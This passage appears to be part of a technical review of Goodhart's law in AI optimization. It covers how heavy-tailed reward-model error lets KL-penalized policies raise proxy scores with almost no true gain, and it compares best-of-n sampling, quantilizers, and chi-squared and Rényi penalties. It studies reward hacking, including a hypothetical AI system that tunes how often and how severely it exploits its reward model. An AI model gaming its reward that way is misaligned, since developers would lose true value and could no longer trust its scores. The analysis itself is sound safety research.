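The average V of the selected options rises at first because most errors are tiny compared with the differences in V, so an option is unlikely to score 0.9 unless its V is near 0.9. Once the threshold is above what a perfect option would score with an ordinary error, every option needs an unusually large error to pass. At a threshold of 1.1, a perfect option needs an error of 0.1 and a worthless one needs an error of 1.1, which is over 1,000 times less likely. At a threshold of 2, the errors needed are 1 and 2, and the perfect option is only eight times as likely to pass. At 10 it is 1.4 times as likely, and at 100 the difference is 3%. When the threshold is so high that V makes no difference to which options pass, the selected options are a random sample, and their average V is the unselected mean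 of 0.5.

The correlation turns negative near the peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate it at the threshold 1 + m, which selects a share of about m/(α - 1). In the limit of small m, it is -1/(α - 1) for exponents above 3 and -√((α - 2)/(2(α - 1))) for exponents between 2 and 3. The worst value, close to -1/2, occurs for exponents near 3. A proxy that correlates almost perfectly with the goal across all options can therefore have a substantial negative correlation with it among the best-scoring ones. At higher thresholds the correlation rises back toward zero, and for α = 3 it is about -1/(6t).

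When the goal and the error both have power-law tails, the correlation among the top scorers tends to 1 if the goal's tail is heavier and to zero if the error's is. In the theorem as printed, the correlation approaches zero from below, but the proof establishes the negative sign only when α_V exceeds α_X by more than 1. For a smaller difference, the theorem's own formula gives a positive correlation. This agrees with the condition p > 1 in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. In the appendix of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the average goal grows without limit when the difference is below 1, because of a few exceptional options, and returns to its unselected mean when the difference is above 1.

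**Lognormal error with a bounded goal.** El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyze this case, so they computed it numerically. For an error with median 1 and standard deviation 1/4, the average goal rose, fell, and then rose to a higher peak as the threshold increased. With a standard deviation of 1/16, the rise only paused. They warn that rounding errors may have affected the results. Because a lognormal error is subexponential and the goal is bounded, the theorem for heavy-tailed error implies that the average must eventually fall back toward 0.5 as the threshold grows. But with a standard deviation of 1/4, the average would still be about 0.57 at a threshold of 100, and an error that large has a probability of around 10^-82.

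### What "weak" and "strong" cover

The label "weak" covers two very different outcomes. With an exponential error and a bounded goal, further selection is useless, while with normal distributions the goal keeps improving indefinitely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* therefore redefines the terms, calling the normal case "benign", a case "weak" when the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and a case "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, the uniform goal with a power-law error is a weak case, because the goal ends at 0.5 rather than 0.

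In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) keep the older sense of "strong" and argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. They say that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely when a proxy leaves so many aspects of human preferences unconstrained. They acknowledge that the results cover only specific families of distributions. But their requirement is too strict even for independent errors. For example, a normal error has a thicker tail than a goal with the tail e^(-v⁴), and selection still raises that goal without limit. If the goal is unbounded, selection does this whenever the independent error's tail is lighter than exponential. The comparison with the goal's tail is decisive only for heavier errors. Their argument would be stronger if it rested on errors that depend on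 the goal, where the goal's average can even fall to minus infinity.

### A rule of thumb for how hard to select

From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a warning for people who know only the correlation ρ between a proxy and a goal. They suggest that selecting a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² - 1)

can be counterproductive. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 warns against selecting less than the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 against less than the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, one would need a correlation of 0.99995.

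The exact numbers deserve little weight. The expression under the root is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal, but the authors convert it to a selected share as if the uniform goal had variance 1, when its variance is 1/12. In the table above, the proxy has a correlation of 0.9996 with the goal, so the rule gives a stopping point at the top 3%, while the actual peak is near the top 0.9%. Stopping at 3% would lower the average V only slightly, from 0.991 to 0.984. Selecting well past the peak would also do little harm for some time, since selecting one option in 20,000 still gives an average of 0.92.

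The rule is less useful when the goal isn't bounded. If the goal and the error both have power-law tails, selection can find very good options, and the decline can begin much later. In one plot by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it begins only when the selected share is about one in four million.

For normal distributions there is no decline, and following the rule leads to worse results. With a correlation of 0.9, an agency that stops at the top 49% gets an average V of 0.73 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting only the top 1% raises that average to 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

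## Maximizing reward under a KL penalty

Threshold selection puts no price on choosing unusual options. The RLHF objective does, through its KL penalty:

E[U] - β · KL(π‖π₀).

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, yet have no more true value than the base policy. This holds however high β is. They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both have tails lighter than exponential, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β falls.

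### A high score for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 concerns only the distribution of scores. If Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε.

To construct P, choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t by multiplying each of their probabilities by the same factor. Then scale down the probabilities of all other scores proportionally so that the total is still 1. Scores above t average more than t, so they now contribute more than c to the mean.

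Let q be the original probability of a score above t. Every probability has changed by one of two factors, so the divergence has only two terms:

KL(P‖Q) = (c/t) · log((c/t)/q) + (1 - c/t) · log((1 - c/t)/(1 - q)).

The first term is the new probability of a very high score multiplied by the log of the factor by which that probability rose. The second term vanishes as t grows.

Suppose scores have the Pareto tail P(U > x) = x^-3, with a mean of 1.5, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100. Those scores average 1,500, so the mean rises by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the probability of a score above t rises from 10^-18 to one in 100,000. The mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

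The table gives the divergence for this and three other tails, with c = 10 throughout. The mean rises by at least about 10 in every case.

| Tail of the scores | Divergence at t = 1,000 | Divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x^-3 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(-√x) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| e^(-x) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

The first term of the divergence is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). With an exponential tail, log(1/q) equals t, so this bound is about c nats however large t is. With a heavy tail, for every a > 0 there are arbitrarily large t at which q exceeds e^(-at). At those t, log(1/q) is less than at, so the bound is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the first term can be too.

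A single sequence of distributions can also have a mean that grows without limit while its divergence shrinks to zero. In the Pareto example, this happens as t grows if the probability of a score above t is set to t^-0.8 instead of 10/t. At t = 10^12, the mean is about 380 higher and the divergence is 0.00000002 nats.

Risk theorists knew of this behavior earlier. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) studies how to guard against a wrong model by computing the worst expected loss over all models within some KL divergence of it. If the model's tail is heavier than exponential, this set contains models with an infinite mean however small the allowed divergence, so the worst case is always infinite. For example, a Pareto distribution with tail 1/x has an infinite mean, but its divergence from the one with tail x^-3 is only 0.9 nats. Mixing 0.1% of it into the x^-3 distribution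 gives an infinite mean and a divergence below 0.001 nats. The exponential is the boundary case here too, because under mild conditions a distribution has a finite divergence from it exactly when its mean is finite.

The effect also occurs without a sharp threshold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule that usually picks one of n draws at random but occasionally picks the largest. If the probability that a score exceeds x is e^(-√x) and the rule picks the largest draw with probability 1/log n, the KL divergence stays below 1 nat for every n, but the average score grows roughly like log n. With 10^12 draws, the average is about 31, compared with 2 for a random draw.

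### From scores to language models

A language model builds its output by choosing one token, a short piece of text, at a time. Theorem 3 shows that such a policy can still produce the distribution from Theorem 1 if each action has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the final state. RLHF meets both conditions, since choosing a token appends it to the text and the reward model scores only the finished text.

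The proof multiplies the base probability of every text that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other text by another, so that texts scoring above t have a total probability of c/t. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and base distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over scores.

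A policy can reproduce the reweighted distribution over texts by sampling each token from that distribution's conditional probabilities given the preceding tokens. The product of these probabilities along a text is the text's reweighted probability. The KL divergence over whole texts equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the penalty is small whether it is based on the total or the average per token.

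In the Pareto example with t = 1,000, texts that score above 1,000 become ten million times as likely, and all other texts become 1% less likely. Suppose a first token raises the base model's chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a million. The new policy then chooses that token about 11 times as often as the base model. It also boosts later tokens that make such a score more likely, and over the whole of a text that scores above 1,000, the boosts multiply to ten million.

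The proof assumes that an action's result is certain, which isn't true in every use of reinforcement learning. If an agent trades stocks, for example, some of its most extreme rewards come from luck in the market. The agent can change how often it places a bet, but it can't make the bet's lucky outcomes more common, so the proof doesn't apply.

The policies in Theorem 3 would be hard to recognize from their outputs. With t = 1,000,000, only one output in 100,000 scores above t, and the rest have the same relative frequencies as the base policy's outputs. Someone who read 1,000 outputs would have about a 1% chance of seeing one that scores above t. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them, because the base policy writes a text scoring above t with probability 10^-18.

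### The best policy for a given penalty

We can prove without calculus that exponential tilting gives the best policy. Write E₀ for an average under the base policy, and suppose that Z = E₀[e^(U/β)] is finite. The tilted policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z.

For any policy π and any output,

log(π/π₀) = log(π/π*) + U/β - log Z.

Averaging both sides under π, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

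E[U] - β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z - β · KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The unique best policy is therefore π*, and the value of the objective there is

β log E₀[e^(U/β)].

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several related results from one identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. It notes that researchers in physics, control theory and machine learning arrived at the same formula independently. The last term also measures how far a policy falls short of the maximum penalized reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that this shortfall is exactly the KL penalty coefficient times the policy's KL divergence from π*.

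The base policy from the earlier example gives a plain answer scoring 0 with probability 0.999 and an odd answer scoring 5 with probability 0.001. At β = 1, Z is 1.147, so the highest possible value of the objective is log(1.147), or 0.14. The base policy has a value of 0.005. A policy that gives the odd answer half the time has an average reward of 2.5 but a KL penalty of 2.76, so its value is −0.26, which is worse than the untrained base policy's.

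If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, and no best policy exists because the objective has no upper limit. If the scores are capped at n, the best policy for the capped scores achieves an objective of at least β log E₀[e^(min(U,n)/β)] on the original scores. This bound grows without limit as n grows.

Increasing the KL penalty coefficient β doesn't help. With β = 1,000,000 in the Pareto example with c = 10, the construction from Theorem 1 at t = 10^10 still raises the average score by about 15, and the penalty is about 0.05.

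A real language model's scores are bounded, so Z is finite and a best policy always exists. But a few outputs with enormous scores can dominate Z even when the base policy would almost never produce them.

### Why the true value has to be light-tailed

Theorem 1 implies that the proxy score can rise with almost no KL divergence, but it doesn't determine what happens to true value, V. If the proxy were perfect and V itself had the tail x^-3, the same construction would raise V by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. To conclude that these policies bring no true gain, we need a reason why V can't also rise.

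Theorem 2 supplies one. If V is light-tailed under the base policy, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain in V, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero with the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove it with Lagrange multipliers and a continuity argument, but the identity above gives an explicit bound. It holds for any quantity in place of U. Let μ be the base policy's average V, apply the identity to V - μ, drop the last term because it can't be positive, and write s for 1/β. For every policy π and every s > 0,

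E[V] - μ ≤ (1/s) · (log E₀[e^(s(V-μ))] + KL(π‖π₀)).

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The number s is unrelated to the penalty used in training, and we can choose whichever s gives the tightest bound. If V is light-tailed, the right side is finite for small enough s, and the part that doesn't involve the divergence goes to zero as s shrinks. We can therefore choose an s that makes that part tiny, and then any policy with a small enough divergence also has a tiny gain.

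For a standard normal V, the bound is s/2 + KL/s. The best choice is s = √(2·KL), which gives

E[V] - μ ≤ √(2·KL).

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same square-root limit, with a factor for the reward's scale, for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound depends only on the divergence and the base distribution, so no training algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat heavier tails, including exponential ones, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. A divergence of 10 nats can raise the mean of a standard normal variable by at most 4.5, and that of an exponential variable with mean 1 by at most 12.6. For a heavy-tailed variable, the exponential average is infinite for every s > 0, so the bound gives no limit. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space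 via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (2019) uses the same condition, a finite exponential average under the base distribution, to ensure that no distribution at a finite divergence has an infinite mean.

Corollary 1 combines the theorems for the case where V is light-tailed and the proxy score U is heavy-tailed. The error must then be heavy-tailed, because the sum of two light-tailed quantities is light-tailed even if they are dependent. Theorem 3 guarantees policies whose average score goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero, and Theorem 2 implies that the true value of these policies approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. In the Pareto example with t = 1,000,000, a standard normal V could rise by at most √(2 × 0.0003), or about 0.024, while the score rises by 15.

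This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of V. Even if the highest-scoring texts are also better than average, a light-tailed V can't be high enough on such rare texts to raise the policy's average V noticeably.

The corollary rules out a gain but not a loss. The bound on gains needs only a light right tail. A matching bound on losses needs a light left tail too, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities* (2018) requires finite exponential averages in both directions. Suppose the base policy very occasionally writes enormously harmful texts, the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, and the reward model scores exactly those texts highest. The construction could then lower average V by any amount with almost no divergence.

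### Independent errors with light tails

Theorem 4 gives the contrasting, favorable result that the best policy's average V goes to infinity as β goes to zero. As printed, it assumes that V and X are light-tailed, that V has no upper bound and that U has a continuous distribution.

The statement omits the assumption that X and V are independent, which is described as necessary elsewhere in the paper. Without independence, the conclusion can fail. For example, let V be standard normal and let X = -2V. Both are light-tailed, but U = -V, so the best policy drives the average of V to minus infinity rather than infinity. The last step of the printed proof also assumes its own conclusion, that the limit of E[V] is infinite. If X and V are independent, a short direct argument proves the result.

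The weight on each output is e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, their joint density under the best policy is proportional to

[p(v) · e^(v/β)] · [f(x) · e^(x/β)].

The two factors separate, so V and X stay independent, and tilting changes V's distribution exactly as it would if there were no error:

E[V] = E₀[V e^(V/β)] / E₀[e^(V/β)].

The error doesn't appear in this formula. At a given β, a developer with a very noisy reward model gets the same average V as one with a perfect reward model, as long as E₀[e^(X/β)] is finite.

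E[V] grows without limit as β approaches 0, for much the same reason as under threshold selection. For any target c, tilting multiplies the odds of an output with V above c + 1, relative to one with V below c, by at least e^(1/β). This bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and goes to infinity as β approaches 0.

The limit also requires the error's tails to be lighter than exponential, because otherwise there is no best policy at small β. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. E₀[e^(X/β)] is finite only if β is above 1, and the average V is then 1/β. The true gain therefore approaches 1 as β falls toward 1, and below 1 the objective has no maximum. Under threshold selection with the same error, the true gain also levels off at 1.

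With a standard normal V and a standard normal error, tilting shifts the mean of each by 1/β and leaves the variances unchanged. Each shift has a divergence of 1/(2β²), so the total is 1/β², and

E[V] = 1/β = √KL.

Optimizing V directly would give √(2·KL), because none of the divergence would go to raising the error. More generally, if the error is normal with standard deviation ε, the total divergence is (1 + ε²)/(2β²), which gives

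E[V] = √(2·KL/(1 + ε²)).

This is the gain from a perfect proxy multiplied by the correlation between U and V, so in this case correlation measures how good a proxy is for optimization. A proxy with a correlation of 0.1 requires 100 times the divergence of a perfect one for the same true gain, but more optimization always helps.

### A fixed penalty or a fixed divergence

The comparison between noisy and perfect reward models holds β fixed, but developers often fix the divergence instead. Both approaches use the same family of policies. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) verifies that when a cap on the divergence binds, the best policy is still an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that the derivative of the divergence with respect to 1/β is (1/β) · Var(U), where the variance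 is under the tilted policy. This derivative is never negative, so reducing β never lowers the divergence.

The two approaches can nevertheless lead to opposite conclusions about how much an error matters. Let V be standard normal, and let the independent error be Pareto with the tail x^-3, but cut off at 1,000,000. Because the error is bounded, a best policy exists for every β. Its average V is exactly 1/β. At β = 1, the true gain is 1, the same as with a perfect reward model. But this policy's average error is about 999,999, and its divergence from the base policy is about 54 nats.

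If the developer allows only 5 nats of KL divergence, β has to be about 23,800, and the true gain is 1/β, or about 0.00004. The best policy gives about 12% of its probability to outputs with errors near 1,000,000, and nearly all of the divergence comes from making those outputs more common.

We can see why by comparing how much an extra nat of divergence raises the score when used on V and when used on the error. Raising the average of a standard normal V from 0 to v takes v²/2 nats, so at that point further divergence raises the average at a rate of 1/v per nat. At the best policy with a limit of 5 nats, using more divergence on the error raises the score at a rate of β = 23,800 per nat. The best policy therefore raises V only until 1/v falls to that rate, at v = 1/23,800.

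The table shows the true gain in V under the policy with the largest average score, for several independent errors and budgets. V is standard normal throughout.

| Error | Gain at 5 nats | Gain at 50 nats | Gain at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 10 | 14 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
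| Pareto, cut off at 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.04 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the true gain is almost zero at 5 nats and close to the normal case at 100. It takes about 50 nats for the policy to produce almost only outputs with errors near the cutoff. After that, the error can grow little, and further divergence mostly increases V. An exponential error can always grow further, so the true gain never exceeds 1.

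At small budgets, the capped Pareto error also makes the divergence very sensitive to β. The tilted policy mixes ordinary outputs with outputs that score near 1,000,000, so Var(U) is very large. Starting from the 5-nat policy, lowering β by 1% adds about 2 nats. A developer using a fixed β would have to choose it very precisely to get a moderate divergence.

Raising the cutoff reduces the gain at a fixed budget. With a cutoff of one billion, the gain at 5 nats falls to about 0.00000006, and it approaches zero as the cutoff rises further. This supports a conjecture by Kwa and colleagues that true value is likely to stay near the base level when developers cap the divergence and the error is heavy-tailed. They imagine an AI system that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how severe each exploit is. More severe exploits raise the score but add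 divergence, so the system has to reduce divergence elsewhere. When exploits already supply most of the score, making them less frequent lowers the reward a lot, while letting quality fall lowers it very little.

With no cutoff, the outcome is less clear because the reward no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. A policy could use nearly all of its 5 nats to raise V by about 3.2, and the remaining 0.0003 nats to raise its average score by another 15 through rare, enormous errors. Still rarer errors could raise the score without limit while using even less divergence. Policies with a large true gain and policies with none can therefore both reach any average score, and the theorems don't determine which kind training would favor. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the bad policies as one family among many high-scoring ones. With a fixed β, they think the reward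 and the divergence would more likely both go to infinity, which could allow V to rise too.

One variant of the objective does single out the bad policies. Suppose the developer passes the average score E[U] through a bounded increasing function, such as a sigmoid, before subtracting the KL penalty. If U is heavy-tailed, policies can bring the first term arbitrarily close to its upper bound with almost no divergence. The objective then approaches its best possible value only if the divergence goes to zero, and by Theorem 2 a light-tailed V can't end up above its base level. Applying the bounded function to each score before averaging would instead remove the heavy tail.

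## Best-of-n sampling, quantile selection and penalties other than KL

A KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed error because it barely increases when a very rare output becomes millions of times as common. Kwa and colleagues say other kinds of regularization might do better. Best-of-n sampling and quantile selection cap how much more common any output can become, while chi-squared and Rényi divergences penalize large increases heavily.

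We can compare these methods on one example. Let V be standard normal under the base policy, and let the error be independent of V, with Pareto tail x^-3. The base policy then has an average score of 1.5 and an average V of 0.

### The best of n draws

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how outputs rank. Give each output a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores below it. If no single output is common, the rank of a random draw is uniform, and the highest of n ranks has density n·t^(n-1). The KL divergence of the winner's rank from a uniform one is

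∫₀¹ n t^(n-1) log(n t^(n-1)) dt = log n - (n-1)/n.

This is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, however heavy the tail of the scores is.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy, although researchers had often treated it as exact. If the base policy has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula treats every draw as a new candidate, even though most draws here are repeats. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n-1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10^-9. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, which a model almost never produces twice, and unreliable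 for one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate of the divergence based on the probability of the selected output. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

The table shows the average V of the winner in our example, and with a standard normal error for comparison.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Average V, normal error | Average V, Pareto error |
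|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With the Pareto error, the average V peaks at about 1.2 when n is around 20. At n = 1,000,000, the winner has an average score of about 135, nearly all of it error.

The theorems about threshold selection explain both columns. Suppose the second-highest of the n scores is s. The winner is a random draw from the outputs that score above s, so best-of-n sampling is threshold selection with a random threshold. This threshold rises as n grows, so the winner's average V returns to E[V] under the conditions of the heavy-tailed theorem and grows without limit under those of the light-tailed theorem.

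Theorem 5.3 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the score under best-of-n sampling, but not the true gain. If the score's tail is no heavier than e^(-x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0, the average score of the best of n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). From this they infer, in a conclusion that sounds more optimistic, that best-of-n sampling avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. However, when the error has the tail e^(-√x), the true gain still disappears even though the score grows slowly, as the theorem predicts. The best of a million draws then has an average score of about 209 and an average V of about 0.04.

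### Quantilizers

A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed-form definition in which options above the cutoff have their base probability divided by q, options below it have zero probability, and options tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability.

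No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(y) is the harm that output y does, and harm is never negative, then

E[c] ≤ E₀[c]/q,

where E₀ is again the average under the base policy. If the base policy writes a dangerous text once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model gives those texts its highest scores. A KL penalty gives no such limit if harm has a heavy tail. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because the density n·t^(n-1) is never above n.

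*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any of them. The essay also raises the question of how a designer would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the designer sets the cutoff by hand. The paper leaves open whether an agent could adjust it while learning.

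The cap also applies only to each quantilized choice separately. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 successive decisions with q = 10%, it can make a particular sequence of decisions up to 10^20 times as likely as under the base distribution.

A quantilizer bounds harm but doesn't guarantee benefit. It is threshold selection with the threshold set by q, so under heavy-tailed error average V approaches the same limit as q shrinks. In our example, average V peaks at about 1.3 when q is around 8%, then falls to 0.74 for the top 1%, 0.31 for the top 0.1% and 0.03 for the top one in a million.

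### Chi-squared penalties

Write w for the factor by which a policy multiplies an output's base probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E₀[(w - 1)²].

KL divergence averages the log of w under the new policy, while chi-squared divergence is the new policy's average of w itself, minus 1. Without the logarithm, rare outputs are no longer discounted. In the previous Pareto example with c = 10, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 shrinks the KL divergence almost to zero but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

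This works for any score with a finite variance. Let Z be any quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the base policy. The average of w is 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E[Z] - μ| = |E₀[(w - 1)(Z - μ)]| ≤ σ√χ².

If Z is the score, the bound prevents a small divergence from inflating the average score much. If Z is the true value V, the bound limits losses as well as gains. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 can't change average V by more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. If the error has infinite variance, as a Pareto error does when its exponent is 2 or less, the bound doesn't limit how much the score can be inflated.

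With a finite variance, the objective E[U] - β·χ² has a best policy. It multiplies each output's probability by

max(U - t, 0)/(2β),

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight therefore rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. Because V is standard normal and independent of the error, the integration by parts behind Tweedie's formula also gives its average V:

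E[V] = P₀(U > t)/(2β),

where P₀ is the probability under the base policy. At large β, t lies below almost every score, so the gain is close to 1/(2β) and increases as β falls. At small β, scores above t are so rare that the numerator falls faster than the denominator. In our example, the gain is then about 4√β, which goes to zero.

| β | Average score | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
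| 1 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 47 | 0.13 |
| 0.0001 | 150 | 0.04 |

The chi-squared penalty keeps the score finite at every β, but a developer can still choose a β at which optimization yields no true gain. With a standard normal error, the gain would keep growing as β fell.

The methods differ more when we hold the KL divergence at about 5 nats. With a KL penalty, a best policy exists only if the error has a cutoff, so the first row again uses a cutoff of 1,000,000.

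| Policy at about 5 nats | Average score | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Best under a KL penalty | 120,000 | 0.00004 |
| Best of 400 draws | 10 | 0.53 |
| Quantilizer, top 0.67% | 8 | 0.62 |
| Best under a chi-squared penalty | 13 | 0.51 |

The base policy produces errors near 1,000,000 about once in 10^18 outputs, and only the KL-penalized policy can make them common enough to matter. Taking the best of 400 draws makes them at most 400 times as likely. The last three policies are all past their peak but keep a substantial gain.

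### Rényi penalties

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = log(E₀[w^α])/(α - 1).

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the log of the largest value of w, the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's. Zhang and colleagues show in their Lemma 5.1 that the best policy under a cap on D_α multiplies the base probabilities by a constant times max(U - t, 0)^(1/(α-1)), where U is the proxy score and t is a threshold. At α = 2 this multiplier is linear in U above t, as with the chi-squared penalty. As α grows, the exponent approaches 0 and all scores above t get nearly the same multiplier, as in a quantilizer.

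Hölder's inequality generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. A cap on D_α limits the average score if the base policy's scores have a finite moment of order α/(α-1). That order is 2 for chi-squared, 1.1 for α = 10 and 5 for α = 1.25. With the Pareto tail x^-3, moments of order 3 and above are infinite, so the bound requires α > 1.5. At α = 1.25, the construction that defeats a KL penalty still works. Its divergence is about 0.07 at a threshold of 10^6 and 0.00007 at 10^12, while the average score is about 15 above the base policy's at both thresholds.

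Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues covers tails no heavier than e^(-x^θ), which have finite moments of every order, so any α above 1 is enough. For every policy, it bounds the rise in the average score by

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the scores and K depends on α and θ. For large divergences, this is much tighter than Hölder's inequality, whose bound grows exponentially with D_α. For small ones it is very loose. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the constants in the paper allow a rise of more than 300 times C even when the policy hasn't moved at all. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation at a fixed divergence, and it doesn't involve V.

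A cap on Rényi divergence also works differently from a penalty. A policy that produces only outputs scoring above t, with the same relative frequencies as the base policy, has Rényi divergence log(1/q) for every α, where q is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. Its KL divergence is also log(1/q). Under a heavy tail, t eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log(1/q) as t increases, so the objective E[U] - β·D_α has no upper limit for any α.

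In our example, a policy that always scores above 1,000 has an average score of 1,500 and a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. A Rényi penalty discourages occasional exploits more strongly than KL does. With α = 2, a policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs has a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. But a policy that always exploits the error has the same divergence under both, so the Rényi penalty discourages it no more than KL does. The chi-squared penalty is stronger in this case because it uses χ² rather than log(1 + χ²).

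### Guarantees about true value

Two lines of work go further and bound the true value itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with true reward under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy. In the notation used here, their Theorem 5.1 is

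ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU/σ_U - √((1 - r²)χ²)),

where ΔV and ΔU are the policy's average gains over the base policy, and σ_V and σ_U are standard deviations under the base policy.

The proof subtracts r times the standardized true value from the standardized score. The remainder has variance 1 - r² under the base policy, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can't rise by more than √((1 - r²)χ²). Any further rise in the score must come from V. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of V, or either to have a light tail.

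In our example, r is 0.76. At β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a gain in V of roughly 0.5, and the actual gain is 1.1. At β = 0.01, the theorem's lower bound on the gain is about -5, so it does not guarantee that the policy beats the base, although the policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that optimizing the right-hand side is not guaranteed to raise true reward, and that such a guarantee is difficult in general. But for a model that writes a single text, with scores that have a lower bound, mild optimization under a chi-squared penalty does guarantee a gain if U and V are positively correlated. When β is large enough, no output's probability reaches zero, and the best policy's gain in V is exactly the covariance of U and V divided by 2β. The guarantee ends when β is small enough that the policy gives some outputs zero probability.

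The experiments support replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty less strongly than the theorem might suggest. In the language model experiments, a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results, which was 0.27 across five training runs.

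In simulations with many steps, the choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less than whether the penalty compared the policies' actions or the situations those actions led to. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses could lead to very different blood glucose levels. Penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy's true reward of -72,600. Penalties on the states and actions visited raised it to -47,600 with chi-squared and -48,900 with KL.

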